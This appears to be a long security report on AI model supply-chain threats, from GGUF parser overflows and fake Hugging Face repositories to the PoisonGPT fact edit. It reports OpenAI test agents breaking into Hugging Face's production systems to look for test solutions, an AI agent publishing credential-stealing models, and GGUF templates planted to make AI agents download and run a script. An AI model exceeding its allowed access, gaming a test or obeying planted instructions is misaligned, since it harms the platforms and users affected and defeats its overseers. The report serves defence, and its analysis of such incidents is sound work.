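Tenable's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an overflow in the llama.cpp function that opens GGUF files. The developers fixed it but missed some areas, and eight months later *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described another overflow in the same function. It let an attacker use a file to write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory.

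In May 2026, an anonymous poster to a security mailing list, 135266653 (2026), in *Security Advisory*, reported several more flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers. One, critical by the poster's own rating, was that the reader set no upper limit on the alignment value, a setting in the file that determines how much padding separates the tensors.

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama's best-known flaw of 2026, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama, exposed the server's memory without an overflow. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that an attacker could give the server a GGUF file that declared a tensor extending past the end of the file. When the server quantised the model, it kept reading into other parts of its memory and saved what it found as weights. That memory could include other users' conversations and passwords for other services.

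The attacker could then tell the server to push the new model to their own registry, so this time the hostile registry received the data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither creating nor pushing a model required a login.

This code is in Go, which normally stops a program from reading outside its reserved memory. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799 · Ollama · Ollama* (2026), the reader used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses that protection. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a very similar leak during quantisation, CVE-2026-5757.

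Many operators had no reason to install the update quickly. According to NewMaxx (2026), the fix was released on 25 February, more than two months before Cyera disclosed the flaw. The original release notes did not mark the release as a security update, and the flaw received its CVE number only on 28 April.

| Published | Program and flaw | Fixed in | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 July 2025 | llama.cpp, CVE-2025-53630 | commit 26a48ad | Tenable |
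| 12 March 2026 | llama.cpp, CVE-2026-27940 | build b8146 | INCIBE |
| 24 March 2026 | llama.cpp, CVE-2026-33298 | build b7824 | Lutra Security |
| 4 May 2026 | Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | version 0.17.1 | INCIBE |

Build b7824 is older than b8146. Someone who updated llama.cpp only far enough to fix the flaw published on 24 March would still have the one published on 12 March.

Similar errors occur outside the GGUF reader. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) describes an unchecked multiplication in the llama.cpp code that restores saved sessions. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a write outside reserved memory in llama.cpp's network server. Build b12658 fixed the server error in November.

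### Which checks help

| Check | Against a path in the digest field | Against false sizes in a GGUF header |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTTPS | No, a hostile registry can have a valid certificate | No |
| Comparing each layer with its digest | No, the server has already written the file | No, the malformed file matches its own digest |
| Accepting only 64 hexadecimal digits | Yes | No |
| Checking sizes before reserving memory | No | Yes |
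| Isolating the server | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Allowing only chosen registries | Yes, unless an attacker controls one of them | Only if the file comes from another registry |

Verifying a file chunk by chunk, as a Xet client can, does not detect a malformed header either, because each chunk of the malformed file matches its digest.

A reader can catch an overflow by dividing before it multiplies. In the 16-bit example, the tensor has 33,000 weights of 2 bytes each. At most 65,535 / 2, or 32,767, such weights fit, so the reader should reject the file.

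The reader should also check that each tensor lies within the file. Adding the tensor's starting position to its size and comparing the sum with the file's length is unsafe, because that addition can overflow too. For example, if a 10,000-byte file declares a 60,000-byte tensor starting at byte 9,000, the sum is 69,000, which wraps to 3,464 in 16 bits and passes the test. It is safer to check that the starting position is within the file, then subtract it from the file's length. In this example, 1,000 bytes remain, so the reader rejects the tensor as too large.

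These checks need only the header and a few comparisons per tensor. Checking a file with 1,000 tensors takes about as long when its weights fill 1 TB as when they fill 1 GB, so operators have no reason to skip the checks on large files, although they do have a reason to skip hashing.

Isolation limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. An operator can run Ollama under an ordinary account, make the system's files and Ollama's own program files read-only, and keep unrelated passwords out of its environment. A path traversal flaw would then mostly affect the model store. An attacker could still overwrite another model's weights there, and only rehashing the file would reveal the change. Wiz also said it could attack servers that did not run as root, but it did not publish the details.

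Cornelißen advises operators to allow outgoing connections only to the registries they need. This blocks pulls from an attacker's registry and can also stop the server from pushing leaked memory or private weights there. However, a model on an approved registry may still be unsafe. On 29 November 2026, Cornelißen found a malicious GGUF file still available from Ollama's own registry, which he recognised by the digest in its manifest (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

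Operators who need Ollama on only one machine can also close it to outside requests. Ollama's sample Docker command opens Ollama's port to other computers, and a rule in `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool, does not close it because Docker routes the traffic around the rule. Cornelißen recommends binding the port to the local address, `127.0.0.1`, in the Docker command.

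## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the question of altered models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials for several of its services. OpenAI's technical report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates to 26 August, attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which carried out much of the intrusion. The agents appear to have been looking for the test's solutions.

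An intruder in that position might replace the weights of a popular model, which would affect everyone who downloads it. Hugging Face had to find out whether this had happened to any of more than two million models, nearly all uploaded by other people.

### What Hugging Face reported

Hugging Face published its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after it cut off the agents' access. The company reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It said it had verified that its container images (software packaged ready to run) and published packages were clean. It had revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

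"No evidence of tampering" is a weaker claim than "verified clean", and the difference probably reflects what Hugging Face could check. The company publishes its own images and packages, so it can keep a list of their correct digests. For a model that someone else uploaded, it has only the digests its systems recorded at upload.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Hugging Face now said that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages, which is firmer than its wording of 16 July. The claim still rests on the actions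 that investigators could recover from the agents' own logs, found on an outside machine, and from Hugging Face's platform logs.

The agents did obtain permission to change source code. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the technology firm noze, they took over a GitHub App, an automated account on the code-hosting site. Its `contents:write` permission allowed it to change the files in a code repository, and its `pull_requests:write` permission allowed it to propose changes to one. These permissions apply to source code on GitHub, not to the model repositories, which Hugging Face stores itself. Altered source code could still harm people who download models, for instance if it ended up in the library that fetches them.

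In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds that the agents reached a small set of code repositories and read one secret object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked another 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys. Neither Dubach nor noze addresses whether any of the 136 keys gave write access to model storage, which matters more than how many keys there were.

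### Where the accounts differ

noze describes the five datasets as holding solutions to the test. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says only that their names and files suggest a connection. Dubach explains that the company softened its wording on 30 July, so noze was probably working from the earlier version. noze also concludes that the review found no access to customer data, which is wrong, since Hugging Face counts the five datasets as customer content.

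According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Dubach reports more narrowly that Hugging Face found none that shipped through its software supply chain. noze also mentions that an agent opened a pull request to probe the automated build system. A GitHub pull request requires a branch containing commits that the target branch lacks, so the agent either used an existing branch or one in a separate copy of the repository, or the finding covers less than noze's wording suggests.

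Accounts of an internal database differ in the same way. noze says that the agents never wrote to it, while Dubach makes this claim only for the nodes that Hugging Face examined. The narrower claims are safer to rely on.

### How much a clean result is worth

Finding no evidence of tampering means more if the check would probably have found it. Let p be the probability, before the check, that an intruder altered a model, and d the probability that the check detects such a change. If the check finds nothing, and it never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to:

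p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose p is 1%. A clean result from a check that detects 90% of alterations lowers p to about 0.1%, but one from a check that detects only 20% lowers it to about 0.8%. In the July 2026 intrusion, p was presumably low before any check, because altering a model's weights would not have helped the agents find the test solutions. If an intruder wanted to plant a backdoor, p would start higher and the same clean result would be less reassuring.

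The value of d depends on the method. According to its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face analysed logs by running AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. Uploads normally pass through a service that records the account and the time, so if the log has no unexplained uploads, nobody changed a model by that route. But an intruder with credentials for the underlying storage might bypass the service, and one with administrator's rights might delete log entries.

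Logs can also be complete but hard to read. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, because the agents had scrambled their traffic. Investigators recovered four times as many after reproducing the key. They could also compare the platform's logs with the agents' own, which makes the finding stronger than one based on a single set of logs. Outside forensic specialists assisted Hugging Face, but noze noted that nobody independent had yet confirmed the results.

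### Checking the stored weights

A registry can check the weights directly by reading them from storage and recomputing their digests. Under content addressing, an overwritten block no longer matches its name. At 1 GB per second, hashing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes one machine 11.6 days. A hundred machines could do it in under three hours, if storage can supply the data that fast.

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every model, but it only works well against widespread tampering. A check of a random 1% of 2.1 million models would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one altered model if an intruder had altered 500, but only a 1% chance if the intruder had altered one. Starting with the most popular models and with any data written between 11 and 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, would make more sense. Selecting data by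 date relies on the storage system's timestamps, which an intruder may also be able to change.

Rehashing fails if the intruder can also replace the digests in the registry's records. To detect such a replacement, the registry needs to compare its records with a list of digests made before the intrusion and kept somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, such as an offline backup. At 32 bytes per digest, a list covering 100 million files takes up only 3.2 GB. Users who noted a model's digests in June could make the same comparison for that model. Even if the digests are unchanged, the registry still has to rehash the weights afterwards to check that the stored data match them.

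A manifest that the publisher signed can take the place of that list, but only for models whose publishers have signed one.

| Check | Weights overwritten in storage | Weights and registry records both replaced | New revision uploaded with a stolen token | Did Hugging Face report using it on models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for write events in logs | Only if the log covers that route | Only if the log covers that route | Shows what looks like an ordinary upload | Yes, it described an analysis of logs |
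| Recomputing stored digests | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Not mentioned |
| Comparing with digests held elsewhere, then rehashing | Detects it | Detects it | Shows that the revision is new, but not who approved it | Not mentioned |
| Verifying the publisher's signature, then rehashing | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, unless the thief also has the signing key | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" means not mentioned in the 16 July statement, the timeline summary, or the accounts by Dubach and noze. Hugging Face may have done more than it reported. For container images and packages, noze does report a comparison with expected digests, which fits the company's stronger wording about them.

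### Write tokens that publishers leaked

An attacker who has a publisher's access token can change a model without breaking into the registry. A token is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. Developers sometimes paste one into their code and then publish the code with the token still in it.

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for such mistakes. SecurityWeek reports that they found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave them access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and VMware. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to organisations' repositories. According to Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023), the researchers gained full control of the repositories of Meta, which develops the Llama models, EleutherAI,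 which develops Pythia, and BigScience, which developed BLOOM.

Someone with one of these tokens could have uploaded altered weights to the official page of a famous model. Xet uploads only changed chunks, so an attacker who altered one continuous gigabyte of a 140 GB model could now upload the change in about 8 seconds at 1 gigabit per second.

TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that Hugging Face removed tokens belonging to whole organisations after a separate breach involving Spaces. Those tokens had made it harder to trace who did what. The company also improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and said it would retire its older read and write tokens once the newer fine-grained ones could do everything the old ones did. A fine-grained token can be limited to the access one task requires, so a thief who steals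 one gains less access.

In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced a way for automated build systems to publish models without a stored token. This removes one place where tokens leak. The change does not protect against an attacker who controls the build system, since that system still has permission to publish.

### The conversion service

In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to propose changes to other people's models without a token for any of them. Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle files to safetensors, and a bot (an automated account) then offered the result to the model's owner as a pull request. The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, so an attacker's code in the file could run.

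HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how an attacker could take over the conversion service by submitting a malicious model. The attacker could then send pull requests to any repository on the platform in the name of the service's bot, and tamper with models that other users submitted. HiddenLayer warned in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* that users who had entered a token to convert a private model might have had it stolen, along with their private models and datasets.

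A pull request does not change a repository until its owner accepts it. In this case, the proposed change was a binary file, which the owner could not review like source code. It also came from an account set up to make such proposals, so the owner had little reason to refuse it.

Comparing digests would not have helped the owner, because even a conversion without tampering changes the file's bytes. The weights should stay the same, however, so an owner could load both files on an isolated machine and compare them tensor by tensor to find any altered weight. For a 140 GB model, this means reading 280 GB, which takes a little under five minutes at 1 GB per second.

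### Why an altered revision can have correct digests

Suppose that a weights file has the digest d. The repository's pointer file contains d, and the identifier of the current commit, c, covers the pointer file. The branch `main`, which users receive if they don't ask for a particular revision, leads to c. An attacker could alter the model in three ways:

1. They overwrite the weights in storage. The digest of the stored data is no longer d, so rehashing reveals the change.
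2. They store altered weights under a new digest, d′, and edit the pointer file inside the existing commit. The commit's contents no longer produce the identifier c, so recomputing the identifier reveals the change.
3. They upload altered weights as a new commit, c′, and `main` moves on to c′. The weights match d′, the pointer file contains d′, and c′ covers the pointer file, so every comparison succeeds.

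Anyone with a write token can commit an altered model in the same way that a publisher releases a genuine update. If the registry accepts the token, it records the upload correctly, and nothing in storage is damaged or inconsistent. Xet's hash trees would confirm that every chunk of the altered model arrived intact.

The publisher is in the best position to notice an unauthorized commit because they know which commits they made, which is a good reason to follow Hugging Face's advice to review recent activity. Until they notice, everyone who downloads `main` gets the altered weights, and copies may stay in local caches after the publisher removes the commit. Users who pinned c before the attack should still get the original.

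Registries for ordinary software have begun to limit what someone can do with a stolen credential. In May 2026, GitHub introduced opt-in staged publishing for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. With it, a new version is not released until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, so a token stolen from a build system is not enough to publish one. A similar rule for models would keep c′ off `main` until the publisher confirmed it.

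PyPI, the registry for Python packages, now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's explanation that an attacker with a stolen token could otherwise have added a malicious file to an old and trusted release. On Hugging Face, adding a file creates a new commit and leaves the old one unchanged, so users who pin a commit already have this protection, but those who download `main` don't, even if the model is old.

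## Altered or fake models published under trusted names

An attacker can publish an altered model without a stolen token, because anyone can open a registry account under a name that resembles a well-known publisher's and upload any file. If a user requests the model from that account by mistake, digest checks will still pass because the download matches the file the attacker uploaded.

### PoisonGPT

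In 2023, the security start-up Mithril Security uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, to a Hugging Face account called EleuterAI, without the "h". *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited the model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model still correctly answered another question they asked.

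An account in the AI Incident Database adds that the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not mention that the model gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced that the model was malicious. PoisonGPT is evidence that such an attack is feasible, but Huynh and Hardouin do not report that anyone used the model by mistake.

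In its PoisonGPT demonstration, Mithril Security edited EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B to give a false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the misspelt name "EleuterAI". The company considered the misspelt name easier to defend against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real page. It was more worried about the edit to the model.

### How the edit changes one fact

Huynh and Hardouin used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method that treats one matrix inside the network as a store of facts. Each of GPT-J's 28 layers multiplies a matrix W by a list of 16,384 numbers, k. This produces Wk, a list of 4,096 numbers that later layers use. ROME treats k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. When the model processes "first man who landed on the moon", that value helps later layers produce "Neil Armstrong".

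The edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the words for the subject and record k in one chosen layer.
2. Search for a new value, v, that makes the model continue the sentence with "Yuri Gagarin".
3. Replace W with a matrix W′ that gives v for the key k and roughly the old values for other keys.

The formula for the last step is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Here u is a list as long as k, and uᵀk is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key j, the value shifts in proportion to uᵀj. ROME computes u from k and from statistics on the keys that ordinary text produces, which keeps the shift small for most of those keys.

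In a toy version with four weights, W has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), the moon landing has the key k = (1, 0), and another fact has the key j = (0.6, 0.8).

- Before the edit, Wk = (3, 2) and Wj = (2.6, 5.2).
- The attacker wants v = (7, 4) and picks u = (0.8, −0.6), for which uᵀj = 0.
- The formula gives W′ the rows (7, −2) and (4, 3.5).
- After the edit, W′k = (7, 4) and W′j is still (2.6, 5.2).

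The edit changes all four weights but only one of the two facts. In GPT-J, the matrix has 16,384 × 4,096 weights, which is about 67 million, or 1.1% of the model. The edit can slightly alter all of them.

### Why size and benchmarks miss it

The altered model W′ has the same number of weights as the original W, in the same number format, so the two are the same size to the byte (about 12 GB if each weight takes 2 bytes). Their safetensors headers would also be identical.

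Altering the file changes its digest, so anyone who compared the altered file with the digest on EleutherAI's own page would have found a mismatch. But a user who has mistaken EleuterAI for EleutherAI will look up the digest on the fake page, where it matches the altered file.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A registry that used ToxiGen as an entry test and accepted the original would also have accepted the altered model. The result is weaker evidence for their other claim, that the edit did not change the rest of the model's knowledge, because ToxiGen barely tests knowledge of history.

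A benchmark of historical facts would probably do little better. If one of its 10,000 questions was about the moon landing, the edit would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. The tester also doesn't know which fact to ask about. If an attacker could have chosen any of a million facts (a made-up figure), a tester who asked about 10,000 of them would have a 1% chance of including the altered one.

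Comparing the weights with the original works much better if the user knows which model is the original. The two files would differ in a single matrix. If the user subtracts the old matrix from the new one, every row of the result is a multiple of the same row, apart from rounding. Ordinary further training usually changes many matrices and would be unlikely to leave that pattern. The comparison shows that someone made a targeted edit, but finding out which fact they changed takes more work.

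A registry could automate part of this comparison. About 134 MB of the 12 GB would be new, so a system like Xet would detect that nearly 99% of the upload was already stored under EleutherAI's name. Many honest derivatives also share data with a famous model, so the overlap is a reason to inspect the upload but doesn't prove an attack.

Retraining the model from its published data and code does not reveal whether its weights were altered. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in GPUs and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even for someone who could afford the computing time. They proposed instead to record provenance cryptographically during training with AICert, a tool their company was about to launch.

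### When a name changes hands

A correctly spelt name can also lead to the wrong model. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described a weakness it calls Model Namespace Reuse. Hugging Face identifies each model by its account name and model name, and programs use that pair to fetch it. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can then register the account name.

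Unit 42 uses an invented company, DentalAI, to show how an attacker can take over the name of a deleted account. The company's model, `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model get a 404 "not found" error. An attacker can then register the name DentalAI and upload a model called toothfAIry, and the programs start working again with the attacker's files. An operator who sees the error disappear may assume that the registry had a temporary fault.

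If the model has moved, programs that use it may never show an error. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, transfers the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for `DentalAI/toothfAIry` to the new address, so nobody has to change their code. Once an attacker registers the old account name and creates a model at the old address, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model.

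Unit 42 tried this on two cloud platforms that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, it found models whose authors no longer had a Hugging Face account but which still carried Google's green check mark. The mark meant that Google had verified the model could run on Vertex AI, but it didn't guarantee who currently controlled the account name. Unit 42 registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects out from the victim's machine and lets the attacker enter commands on it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the team gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

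| Where | What Unit 42 found | Change it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Vertex AI | It ran commands in a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud | Google scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment |
| Azure AI Foundry | It ran commands with the permissions of the machine serving the model | None |
| Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns | Several models in the catalogue had names that anyone could register | None |
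| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects referred to such names | None |

Google started its scans after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. The scans probably stop most of these attacks, since abandoned names can stay unused for a long time. But a scan that only looks for missing authors could fail if an attacker registers a name within hours of its deletion, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Comparing the account's internal identifier or creation date with earlier records would detect these cases.

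Hugging Face could prevent the attack by never releasing the name of a deleted account that had published models. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about its findings. It considers anyone who fetches models by name alone to still be at risk.

The team used a reverse shell because it makes the takeover easy to prove. An attacker could instead upload the original dental model, edited to miss one kind of damage. A malware scanner would find nothing, and the clinic would see a model of the expected size that mostly gave the expected answers.

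### Fake repositories in 2026

Criminals have mostly used cruder fakes, which run malware on the machine that loads them. On 7 May 2026, researchers found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which imitated `openai/privacy-filter`, a real model OpenAI had released the month before. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a file, `loader.py`, that fetched a program for stealing data from Windows computers.

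The fake was among the site's top trending repositories. The Hacker News reported that it had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and that someone was suspected of inflating the number. If so, the attackers faked the popularity that many users take as a sign of safety.

Another campaign began in September. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models and targeted people who run GPU servers with Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for serving models. The attack relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code` rather than on a software flaw.

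The most popular fake, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese registry, removed the accounts behind the first wave of fakes after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

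`qwen2-tiny` had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October, but Pluto Security warned that this is not a count of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which also suggests that far fewer machines mined for long than the download count implies. Nine machines, apparently from one cluster, started mining together and stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

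JFrog, which sells tools for managing and scanning software, found another set of fakes on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. An AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and directed by an unknown person, published a model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. The repository contained credential-stealing code in Python files and two pickle files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and in doing so published its own API key and database password.

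Five hours later, the same account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Unlike PoisonGPT, the Llama and Mistral fakes came from an account that did not pretend to be the models' developers, Meta and Mistral. Many people publish their own tuned versions of open models under names like those of the fakes. A tuned version should have a different digest from the original, so users have no official digest to compare it with.

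### Fakes without weights

Checking file sizes can expose a repository that has no weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, thousands of times more than the Python files and settings in a repository, which usually come to less than a few megabytes. Anyone who looked at the file list of `mistral-7b-utterance` could have seen that the model was missing. This check would not detect an altered GPT-J, because it is exactly the same size as the original.

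*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar case from March. The repository's only "weights" were a 10.2 KB pickle file containing a reverse shell. The smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion parameters and takes up 1 GB, roughly 100,000 times as much. The repository was online for three days and had 108 downloads.

The name `qwen2-tiny` made the attacker's small file plausible, because developers publish models of a few megabytes, with random weights, to test whether their software loads a given architecture. People who download these models are also likely to be running automated tests on servers, where nobody looks at the file list.

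In the fakes that JFrog found, the configuration file pointed Transformers to Python files in the repository for the model's architecture. With `trust_remote_code` on, the library runs those files before it reads any weights, so the loader reports that the weights are missing only after the code has run. A size check therefore has to come before loading. A program could multiply the number of parameters in the model's name or settings by the bytes per parameter, and stop if the total size of the weights in the file list is far below the result.

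Malware scanners did poorly on all of these models. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either found no issue with the March fake or not finished scanning it. Antipov reports that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code in `qwen2-tiny` did. Hugging Face gave no warning about `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no pickle files to scan.

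The malware in the fake Llama and Mistral models could also bypass a rule that lets a model server connect only to approved registries, if Hugging Face was one of them. It uploaded stolen credentials to a Hugging Face repository, using a write token included in the malware. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that write to it. To distinguish the two, a company proxy has to decrypt the HTTPS traffic, which creates a risk of tampering.

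### How pinning works

A program that calls `from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry")` gets the latest commit on the `main` branch of whatever repository currently has that name. Unit 42 recommends adding a commit identifier, as in `from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")`. A real identifier has 40 characters, and it is best to include them all.

Suppose a clinic pinned the model to a specific commit before DentalAI deleted its account. After an attacker takes over the name, the clinic's program stops with an error because the attacker's repository doesn't contain that commit. The attacker could upload the original history to make the download succeed, but the clinic would then get the original model, since the commit identifier depends on the contents.

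| Case | Would pinning have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| PoisonGPT | No, the user would have pinned the altered model |
| Name registered again after a deletion | Yes, if the user pinned before the takeover |
| Name registered again after a transfer | Yes, if the user pinned before the takeover |
| `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` | No, the repository was a fake |
| Fake Qwen2, Llama and Mistral models | No, but a pin would block any worse code added later |
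| New commit uploaded with a stolen token | Yes, if the user pinned before the theft |

Pinning a commit keeps the user on the version they first chose, even if that version is malicious. For the JFrog case, ThreatRoundup advises pinning a commit and reading the repository's Python files before allowing them to run, but only reading the files would have helped there. A signature tied to the publisher's identity could also help the user make the right first choice, if they check that the signer is the organisation they had in mind.

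*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign in which an account uploaded GGUF files containing hidden malware and later changed the chat template to trigger it. Someone who had pinned the first revision would still have had the malware on their disk, but would not have received the trigger.

A pin can also cover less than it seems to. The `revision` setting accepts branch and tag names, which a repository's owner can move to another commit, so `revision="v1.0"` gives no protection against a new owner. The tokenizer needs its own pin if the program loads it with a separate call. A configuration file can also make Transformers load Python code from a different repository, and unless the user pins that code with the `code_revision` setting, they will get its latest version.

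Pinning cannot bring back files that the owner has deleted. Unit 42 therefore suggests that organisations with sensitive systems scan a model and copy it to storage they control. For a model like Kimi K3, the copy takes up 1.56 TB, and each later version whose weights have all changed needs the same amount again.

### The cost of missed fixes

A user who pins a model to a fixed version stops receiving fixes. If the developer corrects a chat template that formats conversations wrongly, or closes a security hole in the repository's Python code, the pinned copy keeps the fault until someone updates the pin. A server that has cached the pinned files can also keep loading them, without any warning, after Hugging Face disables the repository as malicious.

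Moving the pin is easy to justify when only small files have changed. A reviewer can read the differences in a template or a Python file line by line, and `huggingface_hub` does not need to download the unchanged weights again. A GGUF file, however, contains both the template and the weights, so correcting one line of the template changes the whole file's digest. The reviewer then has to compare the tensors in both versions to confirm that the weights are the same. If the weights have changed, the reviewer has to rely on tests and on trust in the publisher.

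Waiting before adopting a new revision is a reasonable compromise. A 14-day wait, for example, would have kept out the fakes that JFrog found, which Hugging Face disabled on the day they appeared, and the March Qwen2 fake, which lasted three days. It might not have been enough for the autumn Qwen2 campaign, which continued for weeks under changing accounts. The rule also depends on somebody else finding the problem during the wait, which is much less likely with an edit like PoisonGPT's than with a script that mines cryptocurrency. For urgent security fixes, an operator can make an exception if only human-readable files have changed.

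## Malware hidden in GGUF model files, November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. An account called Mir2k had hidden a Windows program in two of them. The other three came from an account called timdedid and contained instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

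Loading these files was harmless in itself, because GGUF stores weights as plain data. The Mir2k attack worked only if the user ran a command that the model printed, and the timdedid attack worked only if the model was controlling an agent with permission to run commands.

### What the scan covered

Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading all of it in one day would require a connection of about 237 gigabits per second, so Düzgün presumably read only parts of each file. The settings and the table of tensors are near the start of the file, and the registry supplies its length. An earlier survey of GGUF templates, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, fetched only the header and template.

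The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 of these, and the three timdedid models had 482 together. The headline of Düzgün's post describes the total as "2400+ victims", although Düzgün explains in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

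The figure is an upper limit only on the number of people affected through direct downloads up to that date, although Düzgün and Faisal both treat it as a limit on everyone affected. Faisal gives a later count of 2,807, and Cornelißen found a copy on Ollama's registry with another 173 downloads.

Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 226,310, or about one in 45,000. The search looked only for suspicious templates and data outside the tensors, so this rate doesn't show how common it is for models to have data hidden in their weights or to be trained to misbehave.

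### The unread end of a GGUF file

For each tensor, the table in a GGUF file gives an offset, which is the tensor's distance from the start of the weights, and enough information to calculate its size. The model therefore ends at:

start of the weights + the largest value of (offset + size)

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the ranges that the table lists, so data after the last tensor does not affect the model or cause a warning.

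Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000, and the last tensor has an offset of 4,480,000,000 bytes and a size of 20,000,000 bytes. The model ends at byte 4,506,000,000. If the file is 4,517,970,000 bytes long, its last 11.97 MB belong to no tensor. The first Mir2k file had about this much extra data, consisting of an 11.47 MB program (ThreatRoundup's figure) followed by roughly half a megabyte of filler. The extra data makes the example file 0.27% longer, and a quantised copy made by a stranger has no official size to compare it with.

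The safetensors loader rejects a file like this because it requires the declared tensors to fill the file exactly. An attacker could still declare the program as an extra tensor or store it as text in the header. Either way, the header would list or contain the extra data, so a scanner could find it without reading the weights.

### Why scanners missed the program

Some scanners read only the last few kilobytes of a large file. In the first Mir2k file, those kilobytes contained filler, and the program started about 12 MB from the end.

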